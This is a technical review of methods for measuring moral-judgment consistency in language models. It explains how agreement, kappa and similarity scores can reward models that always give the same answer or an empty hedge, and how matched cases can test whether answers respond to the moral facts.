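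Tuning seems to reduce variety on those codes alone, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues found that the material found only in the base model's answers was mostly unhelpful. A single chat-model answer often combined useful points that the base model had spread across several answers. The researchers describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

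This is a serious objection to treating every repeated hedge as a loss. It has limits, because the models are old, GPT-4 judged what counted as helpful, and the 50 questions included factual ones such as why parrots can talk. Minority moral positions might fare worse than facts of that kind. Covering both sides also suits some questions better than others. The controversial set includes whether the gender wage gap is a myth and whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A model that presents both sides of the ark question gives plenty of information but doesn't answer it.

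### When models do take sides

Tuned models don't always give neutral answers. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, tested models on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power or how the law should treat sex work. On each issue, both options are the norm somewhere in the developed world. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one option to support for the other. Both large and small models rarely declared neutrality. Their answers were often incoherent, but when they did take stances, those stances were remarkably similar across models.

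Some of the difference from Tam's result probably comes from the format. The midpoint of Nikolaev's scale expresses indifference, and the scale has no option for "it depends". Tam similarly argues that political tests that force a model to agree or disagree rule out a balanced answer, so the apparent left-wing lean that many of them find could be a default produced by the forced choice. *Mind the Gap* fits this explanation, since neutral answers were common when "depends" was an option. Still, Nikolaev's models could have chosen the midpoint and seldom did, which counts against the idea that preference tuning makes models noncommittal in general.

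Whether a model hedges can also depend on the task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models that give balanced answers when writing about an unsettled question tend to take sides when judging two opposing stances. Evaluators who want to know how a model will behave as a judge should therefore test it in that role.

### Default answers in writing tasks

Most people who use a chatbot for politics want a text, such as a speech or a letter, rather than the model's opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on such requests shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing templates, in Swedish, and wrote each request in neutral, positive and negative forms. Another model coded the texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with refusal as a sixth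 code. Human coders had not finished checking its coding when the study appeared.

The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals out of 107 for which at least half of the model's texts received the same code when the requests were neutral.

| Model | Mostly "only pro" | Mostly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
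| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 |

In the Swedish study, no model was mostly against any proposal. "Pro" here means agreeing with the proposal as worded, and the proposals came from both left and right, so the models seem to agree by default. *MillStone* found a similar tilt towards the "pro" side. But the wording of the requests in the Swedish study may have led the models to agree. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues for the euro is following the instruction.

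Two proposals on gender help distinguish holding an opinion from agreeing with whatever is proposed. Bruinsma and colleagues averaged each model's texts on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for). Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Its texts were conservative on both, opposing the first proposal and supporting the second. The other five models averaged +0.83 and +0.79, mildly supporting both the extension of legal recognition and the repeal of the existing law. A tendency to agree with any proposal would produce that pattern.

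Averages of this kind hide the mix of answers behind them. Grok's −0.46 came from 12 texts in favour of a third legal gender, 25 balanced texts and 37 against, with three refusals left out. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean that a model wrote balanced texts or that its one-sided texts cancelled out. Blank answers can also be mistaken for refusals. DeepSeek returned 1,720 blanks, nearly all because it hit the length limit, and coding them as refusals would have raised its refusal rate from 2.9% to almost 10%.

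The positive and negative requests show that users can easily override a default. The models wrote in favour of a proposal 83–93% of the time when asked to explain why it was a good idea, and against it 97–99% of the time when asked why it was a bad one. GPT Chat Latest complied with 83% of the positive requests and 98% of the negative ones, so it wrote balanced texts by default, when nobody specified a side. An evaluator can learn little about a model's own judgment from high compliance, because a competent model can argue for either side on request.

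### Majority answers and shared defaults

An evaluator needs to know how people answer a question before calling a model's repeated answer to it a majority answer. Parikh (2026) made this comparison in *The One-Word Census*, using questions with almost no moral weight. Parikh asked 105 models to name one item in each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and in a separate prompt to pick any word. Each model usually answered every prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when they could pick any word.

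In an older survey of American students, 31% named oak first. In 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the top answer had a larger share among models than among people. The models' top answer often differed from people's, so the models were not always sharpening a human majority. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence of what most people think.

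Parikh's measures also separate conformity from self-consistency. Conformity concerns how closely a model's answers match those of other models. Parikh measured it by surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. A small correction handles answers no other model gave. Parikh measured self-consistency, which is whether a model repeats itself, by dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of samples.

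When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, while the usual answer was cheddar. Gouda is as fixed a default as oak, but an evaluator looking only for answers shared across models would miss it. WizardLM-2 looked more unusual overall, at 3.04 bits, mainly because its answers varied from run to run. When Parikh set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model gave its most likely answer, its score fell to 0.94 bits and its answers became the most conformist in the panel.

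The census also adds evidence to the dispute over which training stage narrows a model's answers. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the panel's favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 58% after DPO. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model already ranked the favourite first among the panel's common answers in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning mostly brought out an existing preference.

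These results don't establish that models share defaults on moral questions. Answers to "Name a virtue" were among the least concentrated, with honesty making up 23% of them.

### Neutrality, conditions and empty hedges

After an evaluator finds a repeated hedge, its cause still matters. The developer may have trained the model to stay out of party politics. The user may have left out a fact the model needs to answer. Or the model may give the same evasive paragraph whatever the question.

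A deliberate policy of neutrality should apply to a recognisable set of issues. *IssueBench* (2025), the benchmark from which the Swedish study took its templates, found that GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of 212 issues, and that this stance was positive or negative on 111 of them. The issues on which it stayed neutral tended to be politically contested, such as the ethics of abortion, as one would expect from such a policy. Hedging on one people's right of return while affirming another's is much harder to defend as neutrality.

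Where to put the boundary is a value judgment. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of the moral-judgment model Delphi, asks whether a neutral position on climate change would follow the scientific consensus or make room for sceptics, and argues that having no stance is often a stance. A developer can still reasonably decide that a chatbot shouldn't tell people how to vote. The resulting consistency is evidence that the model follows the policy, but it doesn't show how the model would answer without it.

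A justified "it depends" identifies the missing fact and explains what would follow from it, while an empty hedge does neither. The invented answers below show the difference.

| Type of answer | May a doctor tell a patient's family her diagnosis? | The patient has agreed. May the doctor tell them? | Should the town ban cars from its centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of political neutrality | "Only with her consent." | "Yes." | "I don't take sides in local politics, but here are the main arguments." |
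| Justified "it depends" | "If she agrees, yes. If not, generally no." | "Yes." | "Yes, if buses can replace most of the car trips." |
| Empty hedge | "There are strong views on both sides, and much depends on the circumstances." | "There are strong views on both sides, and much depends on the circumstances." | "There are strong views on both sides, and much depends on the circumstances." |

An evaluator can tell an empty hedge from a substantive one by checking whether its reasons and conditions change with the case. A quick check is to remove the topic words from a batch of hedges and ask readers to match each one to its question. Empty hedges are usually harder to spot in practice than the ones in the table, because a fluent model can list arguments specific to any topic and still commit to nothing. A more revealing check is to supply the missing fact named in the hedge, which is a simple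 case of changing the moral facts. If the verdict depended on the patient's consent, the model should give one once the prompt states whether the patient consented. If it names another missing fact each time, the conditions probably had no bearing on its answer.

Repeating an uncertain answer can also be the right policy. If a model is 90% sure the answer is yes, saying "probably" every time is better than saying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once. The repeated answers are both concentrated and accurate. They become a problem if the model also says "probably" when the evidence clearly points to no.

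## How consistency scores treat a model that always gives the same answer

After coding a model's answers, an evaluator usually summarizes them with a consistency score. Most of these scores compare the answers a model gives to two variants of the same question. A model that always gives the same answer passes this comparison automatically, unless the variants change what the answer means.

### Four models and 100 cases

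Suppose an evaluator has 100 moral cases, and nearly everyone would agree that the right answer is "yes" for 50 of them and "no" for the other 50. The evaluator asks about each case in two wordings, or frames, and scores four imagined models.

| Model | Raw agreement | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cohen's kappa | Content difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, independently in each frame | 0.82 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
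| Always "no" | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| "No" 95% of the time, whatever the case | 0.905 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports 50:50 every time | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures content sensitivity directly. It is the model's "yes" rate on cases that warrant "yes" minus its "yes" rate on cases that warrant "no", so the accurate model gets 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The other three get zero because their answers don't depend on the case. Without an answer key, evaluators can't compute this figure and have to rely on scores like those in the other columns, including raw agreement, which ranks the accurate model third.

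### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of question pairs that receive the same answer. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, write it as

τ = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[M(e) = M(e′)]

where E is the set of questions, e′ is the altered version of question e, and M(e) is the model's answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and as 0 if they don't.

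If a model says "no" at a fixed rate q regardless of the case, its expected score is q² + (1 − q)². This is lowest, at 0.50, when the model says "yes" and "no" equally often, and rises towards 1 as the model favours one answer more. The accurate model's score follows the same formula, with accuracy in place of q, because its answers match when it is right in both frames or wrong in both. At 90% accuracy, those probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01. A model that judges cases with 95% accuracy scores 0.905, the same as a model that says "no" 95% of the time regardless of the case.

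Anything that concentrates a model's answers, including preference tuning, can therefore raise raw agreement, as it did for the ELECTRA model described earlier.

### Divergence between answer distributions

Raw agreement depends partly on luck, because each answer is a single draw from the model's probabilities. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's answer distributions in the two frames and R is their average,

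JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R)

The preference-tuning objective also uses KL divergence. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. If the split between two answers shifts from 90:10 to 60:40, the JSD is about 0.09.

None of the four models changes its probabilities between frames, so all four have a perfect divergence score of zero. The score correctly shows that the wording had no effect, even for the 50:50 model, whose low raw agreement comes entirely from sampling. But it does not measure whether the case had an effect.

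The accurate model could even come last. Its divergence of zero assumes that it gives each case's right answer in 90% of samples. If its answer to each case never varied within a frame, and its errors fell on mostly different cases in the two frames, it would give opposite answers in 18 of the 100 cases. Its average divergence would then be 0.18 bits, while the other three models would stay at zero.

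Estimating the probabilities from samples also favours constant answers. With ten samples per frame, the 50:50 model would show a divergence of roughly 0.04 bits from chance alone, but the model that always answers "no" would show zero.

### Similarity between free-text answers

Written answers rarely match word for word, so an evaluator needs a looser idea of agreement. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, score n answers to paraphrases of one question as

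Cons = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The sum covers every ordered pair of separate answers, and f measures how well two answers agree. If f is 1 for identical text and 0 otherwise, the formula gives raw agreement again.

Identical answers get the top score under any reasonable f, so a model that answers every question with "There are strong views on both sides" is perfectly consistent. The choice of f matters when the answers vary. Raj and colleagues tested several versions on answers to 3,962 paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions. The answers came from small open models called OPT and, for 100 of the original questions, from GPT-3. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, stayed between 85.6 and 92.3 for every model and setting. The entailment score, for which a separate model judges whether one answer implies the other, ranged from 4.4 to 42.5. One OPT model had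 a BERTScore of 85.6 even though its answers hardly ever implied each other, with an entailment score of 4.4.

Entailment also matched human judgment more closely than BERTScore did. Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent, and their labels correlated at 0.70 with entailment and 0.54 with BERTScore. BERTScore results for a tuned model's essays on moral questions would probably reflect the essays' common style more than their verdicts.

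Raj and colleagues also changed how the models generated text, which shows the effect of concentration fairly cleanly. With no further training, the largest OPT model's entailment score rose from 6.6 to 27.4 when it always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling. Its accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell from 40.0 to 35.2.

Counting contradictions has the same weakness as counting matches. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models to answer moral questions using a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They posed three related questions per scenario, translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst condition, though some of those differences may be justified because the questions introduced slightly different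 moral tensions. A model that gave the same empty hedge to all three questions would have scored 0%, because its answers would not contradict each other.

A simple baseline fixes much of this. The evaluator can compute the same similarity score for answers to different questions and subtract it from the score for answers to paraphrases of the same question. A model that gives the same empty hedge every time scores equally on both, so the difference is zero.

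### Which variants expose which collapse

Paraphrasing a question doesn't reveal any of these collapses, because "no" means the same thing in both wordings. To detect them, the evaluator has to change the question so that the same answer means something different.

A flip pair does this by reversing a single response factor. Suppose the evaluator asks "Do you approve of this action?" and, separately, "Do you oppose this action?" A model that says "no" to one should normally say "yes" to the other. The evaluator converts both answers into a verdict on the action and then counts the matches. The table adds two more imagined models to the original four.

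| Model | Agreement across two paraphrases | Agreement across "approve" and "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Always "no" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "No" 95% of the time | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Reports 50:50 every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always hedges | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always against the action | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flip pair detects a model that always says "no", because that model neither approves of any action nor opposes it. A model that always hedges still hedges when the verb changes. A model that always opposes the action answers "no" and then "yes", as a sound judge would when the action is wrong, so detecting its bias requires cases in which the action is right.

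Multiple-choice questions allow similar reversals. Zhou and colleagues gave 12 models dilemmas with two options, labeled A and B. They swapped the option texts, the labels, or the whole lines, keeping each label with its text. The table compares the scores of two imagined constant responders with those of two real models on 680 ambiguous dilemmas.

| What moves | Always picks "B" | Always picks the first line | Llama-2-13b | Gemma-2b |
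|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the option texts | 0% | 0% | 18.7% | 31.9% |
| Only the labels | 0% | 100% | 10.7% | 88.2% |
| Whole lines | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 39.6% |

Llama-2-13b looks very stable under the whole-line swap alone, but the other two swaps show that it mostly picks "B". Gemma-2b's scores look more like those of a model that picks a fixed line. Zhou and colleagues combine the three scores into one, with a small adjustment for each bias, so neither habit earns a high score. But a model that always chose the more cautious action would still score 100% on all three swaps.

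### Models that say "no" either way

Some real chatbots are strongly biased towards answering "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies, whose designs are described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) faced 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The models tended to answer "no" even when the logically equivalent answer was "yes". The bias appeared again in the second study, which used logically equivalent rewrites of the dilemmas and 474 new participants.

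The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" The researchers asked about both a behaviour and its opposite, such as helping a roommate and not helping. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

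A model that always said "no" would have a gap of 100 points. A model that said "no" to about a third of the questions regardless of content, and answered the rest coherently, would have a gap of 33.7, though other mixtures could produce the same average. These models were far from fully collapsed, but their bias was still at least twice the human figure.

Cheung and colleagues also found that models default to inaction, which a flip pair would not detect. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" doesn't change which option means doing nothing, so the researchers had to change which option required action.

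In the fourth study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed strong biases towards answering "no" and inaction. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that tuning for chatbot use introduced the biases in that model family. But chatbot tuning includes more than preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible.

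### The negation audit

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested newer models with a reversal of this kind. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each under four framings. The simplest pair of framings is "They should do it" and "They should not do it". The other two also mention the action's goal and add a condition, so they change more than the negation. Each model chose "agree" or "disagree" 30 times per framing.

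Elkins and Chun counted an answer as favouring the action if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not". Their Negation Sensitivity Index is

NSI = highest rate of favouring the action − lowest rate

with both rates taken across the framings. On the simple pair, a coherent model scores 0. A model that always disagrees scores 1, because it never favours the action under "should" and always favours it under "should not". The 50:50 model and the model that is always against the action both score 0, so a low NSI doesn't rule out those kinds of collapse.

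Converting the simple-pair results back into raw answers makes the pattern easier to see.

| Models | Agree that they should | Agree that they should not |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

The small models agreed with the proposal and its opposite at nearly the same rates, 24% and 23%, so they rejected both about equally often. An evaluator who forgot to reverse the second answer would call them stable. Elkins and Chun summarise this by adding the two agreement rates and subtracting 1. A model that always disagrees scores −1, one that always agrees scores +1, and a coherent model scores 0. The small open models scored about −0.5, the US models −0.1 and the Chinese models +0.2.

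The average effect can be near zero even when the effects in single cases are large. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has a chance to rob a store. The US models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it and only 2% of the time that he should not.

A model could reasonably reject both statements if it considers the action permissible but not required. This explanation rarely applied, since human coders found that view in only 1 of 198 sampled responses. A more serious problem is that "agree" and "disagree" often misrepresented the models' later reasoning. The models had to choose before giving any reasoning, and in 13% of the sample their reasoning contradicted their choice. For the small open models, the figure was 32%. Of 102 responses labelled as favouring the action, the coders found that 39 did not endorse it, including 25 that opposed it.

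Using the coders' readings, Elkins and Chun estimated support across all the models at 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The small models do default to "disagree", but much of this seems to reflect how they use the label, not a change of moral view. Recording only the label gives the wrong verdict in either case.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds the level that the overall frequency of each answer would produce by chance:

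κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement. To get pₑ, the evaluator multiplies each answer's share in one frame by its share in the other and adds up the products. The model that answers "no" 95% of the time has pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is zero. The accurate model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, so its pₑ is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

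For the model that always says "no", observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. Software may return this as a missing value. If the evaluator then averages only the remaining values, the most collapsed model or question disappears from the results.

A high kappa shows that a model treats some cases differently from others and does so in both frames, but not that it has good reasons. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever the person in the case is a woman and "no" otherwise, and women appear equally often in cases that warrant "yes" and cases that warrant "no". Its agreement and kappa are both 1.00, and its content difference is zero.

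*The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) uses kappa to measure the consistency of in-context learning (ICL), in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. The researchers put 600 such items in 96 prompt formats and calculated kappa between formats that differed in a single factor, such as the instructions or the number of examples. For the eight models they tested, kappa did not exceed 0.75 for any factor.

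Weber and colleagues also worried that a model might score well by always predicting the same label, so they checked the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. The smaller models without instruction tuning leaned more towards a single label, and Weber and colleagues suspected that kappa overestimated their consistency. This concern is misplaced under Cohen's formula, because kappa is undefined when a model always gives the same label. If the model almost always gives the same label and its exceptions don't depend on the item, kappa is about zero. The concern would be justified for raw agreement, or if the software recorded the undefined value as 1.

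The entropy check is worth keeping because it flags cases in which kappa is undefined or depends on a few unusual answers. In the 100-case example, entropy is 0 bits for the model that always says "no" and 0.29 bits for the one that says it 95% of the time. But entropy can't replace kappa, because it doesn't distinguish the accurate model from the 50:50 model, which both have an entropy of 1 bit.

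### When kappa fails

Kappa becomes misleading when nearly all the cases have the same right answer. Suppose the right answer is "no" in 95 of the 100 cases. The accurate model is still right 90% of the time, so its raw agreement stays at 0.82 and its content difference at 0.80. But "no" now makes up 86% of its answers, so expected agreement rises to 0.76 and kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25. If the right answer were "no" in every case, the accurate model's kappa would be zero, as it is for a model that ignores the cases.

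The cases therefore need to be roughly balanced between the answers they warrant. When the split is even and errors are equally likely in both directions, kappa equals the square of the content difference, which is why the accurate model has a content difference of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.64 in the original table. Balancing the set requires some judgment about which answers the cases warrant, but the evaluator needs only the rough proportions, not a verdict on every hard case.

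Label imbalance affected kappa in Elkins and Chun's human coding. The two coders agreed on 81.8% of labels for a response's moral stance and on 87.4% of labels for whether its reasoning matched its decision, but kappa was 0.70 for both tasks. Three-quarters of the final labels in the second task were "consistent", so more agreement was expected by chance, which kappa corrects for.

Elkins and Chun prefer Gwet's AC1 for such data, which gave 0.79 and 0.85. This is reasonable for trained coders, who may use one label often because it is usually right, but AC1 would be a poor choice for detecting collapse. For two possible answers, it sets expected agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one of them, so expected agreement falls to zero as the answers become uniform. The model that always says "no" would score 1.00 and the one that says it 95% of the time about 0.90, while the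 accurate model would stay at 0.64.

### Using accuracy as the reference point

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, ask how consistent a model could be at its level of accuracy. They work with pairs of slightly different questions and count a pair as consistent only if the model answers both correctly. If a model gets a answers right across n pairs, and its errors fall at random, the probability that exactly c pairs are fully right is

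P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. Relative consistency adds up these probabilities for every count up to the model's own. It is the chance that an equally accurate model would be no more consistent.

Relative consistency can rank two models in the opposite order from accuracy. In one example with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy gets 45 pairs fully right and a model with 75% accuracy gets 55. The more accurate model has a relative consistency of 37%, compared with 93% for the other, because a model with 75% accuracy and random errors would usually be more consistent than this one.

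A constant responder's score depends on how the evaluator pairs the questions. In the 100-case example, each pair is two paraphrases of one case. The model that always says "no" gets 100 of the 200 questions right. It gets both answers right in 50 pairs, the most its accuracy allows, so its relative consistency is 100%. The accurate model would typically get 180 answers and 81 pairs right, for a relative consistency of about 76%.

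If each pair instead contains one case where "yes" is correct and one where "no" is correct, the constant responder gets exactly one answer right in every pair, and its relative consistency is practically zero. Johnson and Marasović designed the measure for contrasting questions and recommend pairs in which one question has a feature that the other lacks. Even with such pairs, the measure still assumes that all questions are equally hard. It also requires a known correct answer to each question, so it suits clear moral cases better than contested ones.

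### How much of the variation lies between cases

Another approach needs no answer key. If a model responds to content, its answers should vary more between items than between wordings of the same item. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures this with G, the share of variance that lies between items.

Huang had ten frontier models, in 23 configurations, rate the acceptability of both courses of action in a set of moral dilemmas. The ratings used 24 question forms that varied the wording, the numerical scale, the direction of the scale and how the question described acceptability. A model's stance on a dilemma is its average rating of one course minus its average rating of the other, and can range from −1 to +1. G ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, and in every configuration the stances spread across the whole stance range.

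This is good evidence that these models' ratings had not collapsed. A model that always gave the midpoint, or rated everything as fully acceptable, would have had a stance of zero on every dilemma. The result doesn't apply to other response formats, since the same models showed substantial biases when they had to answer "yes" or "no".

In the 100-case example, the accurate model's "yes" rate is 0.90 on half the cases and 0.10 on the other half. The variance between cases is 0.16 and the total variance of single answers is 0.25, so the share is 0.64, the same as kappa. The share is also undefined for the model that always says "no", because its total variance is zero. The spread, measured as the standard deviation of the "yes" rate between cases, is always defined, and is 0.40 for the accurate model and zero for the other three.

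Both the share and the spread depend on the choice of cases, so a set of very similar dilemmas will produce low values even from a good judge. Neither shows whether the model distinguished cases for morally relevant reasons.

### What to report beside the score

Three additions would let readers interpret a consistency score. The first is the distribution of answers in each frame, with hedges, midpoints and refusals listed separately. The second is the score that a constant responder would get on the same questions under the same coding rules. Different tests detect different default answers, so the evaluator should calculate this baseline for several constant responders, including one that always says "no", one that always hedges and one that always takes the same side. The third is the spread between cases.

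For paraphrases in the 100-case example, the results would look like this.

| | Right 90% of the time | "No" 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| Answers in each frame | 50% "yes", 50% "no" | 5% "yes", 95% "no" |
| Best constant-responder score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread between cases | 0.40 | 0 |

Because the baseline is 1.00, a high score on this test is not evidence that a model responds to the content of the cases. The spread in "yes" rates across cases separates the two models, provided the evaluator allows for sampling noise. With ten samples per case, even the 50:50 model would show a spread of about 0.16 by chance. An evaluator can correct for this by splitting each case's samples in half and checking whether cases with high "yes" rates in one half also have high rates in the other.

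## Testing whether the answer changes when the moral facts change

If a model's answers differ between cases, the cause may be a morally irrelevant detail of the cases. To test whether a particular fact affects a model's answer, an evaluator has to change only that fact and see whether the answer changes in the expected direction.

### Building a matched set of cases

Suppose a nurse leaves her shift ten minutes early to catch a train. In one version, her patients get their tea ten minutes late. In a second version, she leaves nobody to watch a patient whose breathing could stop. Almost everyone would judge her more harshly in the second version, so the harm to patients is a good fact to vary. The two versions are a matched pair because they differ only in that harm.

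A single pair of cases can mislead the evaluator if the model's threshold for condemning an action falls outside that pair. A very strict model might condemn the nurse even for the late tea, because she broke her contract, and so give the same answer twice. A series of cases with rising stakes is less likely to mislead. The evaluator could put a late painkiller and a late antibiotic between the tea and the unwatched patient, and start the series with a case in which the nurse's replacement has arrived early and her manager has told her to go. A model that weighs harm should switch from "permissible" to "not permissible" somewhere in the series and not switch back.

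The evaluator then writes every step in each of at least two wordings, such as a formal one and a chatty one. If only the case with the unwatched patient were chatty, a change in the answer could come from the harm or the tone. The set also needs cases in which the added fact favours "permissible", like the fire in the neighbour's house. Otherwise, a model that became less likely to answer "permissible" simply because the prompt was longer would pass.

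People should check both kinds of change before any model is tested on them. When the moral facts change, they should say whether the verdict should change and in which direction. When only the wording changes, they should confirm that nothing relevant has changed. A general question is not enough for this. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two reviewers audited 100 rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every rewrite kept the core conflict. But one reported unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they agreed no better than chance on which ones. Most of these changes were minor, but checkers would probably do better with specific questions, such as whether the rewrite altered what anyone knew or intended.

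Finally, the model answers each version many times, in a new conversation each time and with the answer options in both orders.

### Separating the two effects

Two imagined models judge the nurse's case. The table shows the probability that each answers "permissible".

| | Trivial harm, formal | Trivial harm, chatty | Grave harm, formal | Grave harm, chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
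| Model B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The content effect is the average for trivial harm minus the average for grave harm. For Model A it is 0.94 − 0.065 = 0.875, and for Model B it is 0.035 − 0.035 = 0.

The framing effect is the average size of the change in probability between wordings at the same level of harm. For Model A, the changes are 0.02 and 0.03, so the effect is 0.025. For Model B, both changes are 0.01, so the effect is 0.01. The average ignores direction because opposite changes would otherwise cancel out. With direction included, Model B's changes would average to zero, because the chatty wording lowers one probability by 0.01 and raises the other by 0.01.

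Model B gives the same answer whether the patients wait for tea or one of them might die, so its answers show no sign that it weighs the harm. Its probabilities are also so close to zero that a framing effect would be hard to detect. An evaluator who varied only the wording would therefore conclude that Model B is steadier.

Measuring the framing effects takes far more data than measuring the content effect. With ten samples per version, the margin of error on Model A's content effect is about 0.15 either way, which is precise enough for an effect of 0.875. But even if wording made no difference to Model B, 50 samples per version would typically show a framing effect of about 0.03 by chance. That is larger than the true framing effect for either model. The evaluator can estimate this chance level by drawing two batches of answers to the same wording and comparing them.

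Repeated samples of one case also don't show how the model answers other cases, so the test needs many matched sets. The evaluator should report the average content effect and the number of sets in which the answer moved in the expected direction. An average of 0.4 could come from a moderate shift in every set, or from a large shift in half of them and none in the rest.

### Stability when only irrelevant details change

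Kilov and colleagues measured framing effects with MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases involve care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, alone or in pairs, in settings that range from family life to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models each listed the morally relevant features of every case. They then repeated the task with irrelevant material added, either a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story before the case, stray details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

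To compare two lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means every feature has a perfect match. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86.

As a baseline, the researchers compared each model's lists for pairs of largely unrelated cases. The baseline scores fell between 0.57 and 0.69. In every condition, every model scored at least about 0.16 above its own baseline.

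The floor offers some protection against generic answers. A model that gave the same list for every case would score no higher than its floor, and a partly generic model would have a smaller gap between its score and its floor. Suppose that half of every list is boilerplate that always matches perfectly, and that the other half scores 0.84 on the same case with added material and 0.60 on unrelated cases. The overall score would be 0.92, higher than any of the eight real models, but the floor would be 0.80. The gap would be 0.12, half of what it would be without the boilerplate.

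However, a model could easily clear this floor by listing only the topic of each case, such as "a nurse, her patients and the end of a shift". That list would stay the same if an irrelevant story were added and would differ greatly from a list about a family tradition, but it would also be the same for the version with the late tea and the version with the unwatched patient. A matched pair like this would provide a harder baseline. If a model's lists for the two versions were as similar as its lists with and without an irrelevant story, the lists would not be tracking the harm.

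A model can give invariant answers without being morally sensitive, so Kilov and colleagues recommend checking the quality of some answers directly. They also acknowledge that their similarity measure may be too coarse. The added material significantly changed the number of features the models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. They think the models mostly divided up the same content differently, but some of the changes could be moral shifts that the measure missed.

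To check the measure, the researchers ran a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Several of its scores fell to about 0.61 or below, which shows that the measure can detect instability. But 0.61 is the average floor of the eight main models, and a weak model that writes erratic lists might have a lower floor.

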